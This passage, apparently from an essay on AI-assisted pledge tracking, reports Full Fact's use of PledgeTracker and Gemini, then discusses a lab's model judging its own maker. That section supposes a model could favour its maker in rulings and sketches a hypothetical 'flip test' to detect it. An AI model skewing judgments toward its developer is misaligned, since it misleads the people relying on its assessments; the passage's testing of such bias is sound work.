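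AI can already help find evidence. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that searches the web for developments on a pledge and arranges them in a timeline. Full Fact's fact-checkers used it in the summer of 2025 on 68 pledges by Britain's Labour government. About 76% of the events it selected were useful, and it selected 55% of the useful ones. The 55% is probably too high, because the fact-checkers could count only events that the system had found before filtering. It still alerted them to a little-noticed court ruling on private school fees, which led them to correct a page. People continued to decide whether the government had kept each pledge.

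Full Fact also uses AI before the ruling stage. According to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, Google's Gemini drafts questions about how most people would understand a pledge's terms. If such questions had been drafted for Calder's tracker in March, one might well have been "Does a paid preview count as a release?"

### When a lab's model judges the lab

The best models are made by the companies being judged. A tracker that uses a Google model to judge whether Google kept its promises has a conflict of interest even if nobody at Google intends one, because the model could pick up a favourable view of its maker during training. A competitor's model could be biased against Google instead.

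Forethought suggests "flip tests", which swap the name of the organisation in otherwise identical cases, but reports no results from them. A tracker could run one on its own archive. Suppose it asks a model to rule on 200 old entries twice, once with the name of the model's maker and once with a competitor's. The model changes its ruling on 14 entries, and 12 of the changes favour its maker. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the tracker should stop using that model for cases involving its maker. The test would miss some bias, because a model may recognise a famous safety framework from its wording even with the name changed.

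A tracker that pastes a leaked OpenAI memo into a model hosted by OpenAI sends the memo to the company the source is trying to expose. For confidential evidence, the tracker should run an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model is somewhat weaker. It can also keep the exact version of the model, so that a panel hearing an appeal a year later can repeat the analysis.
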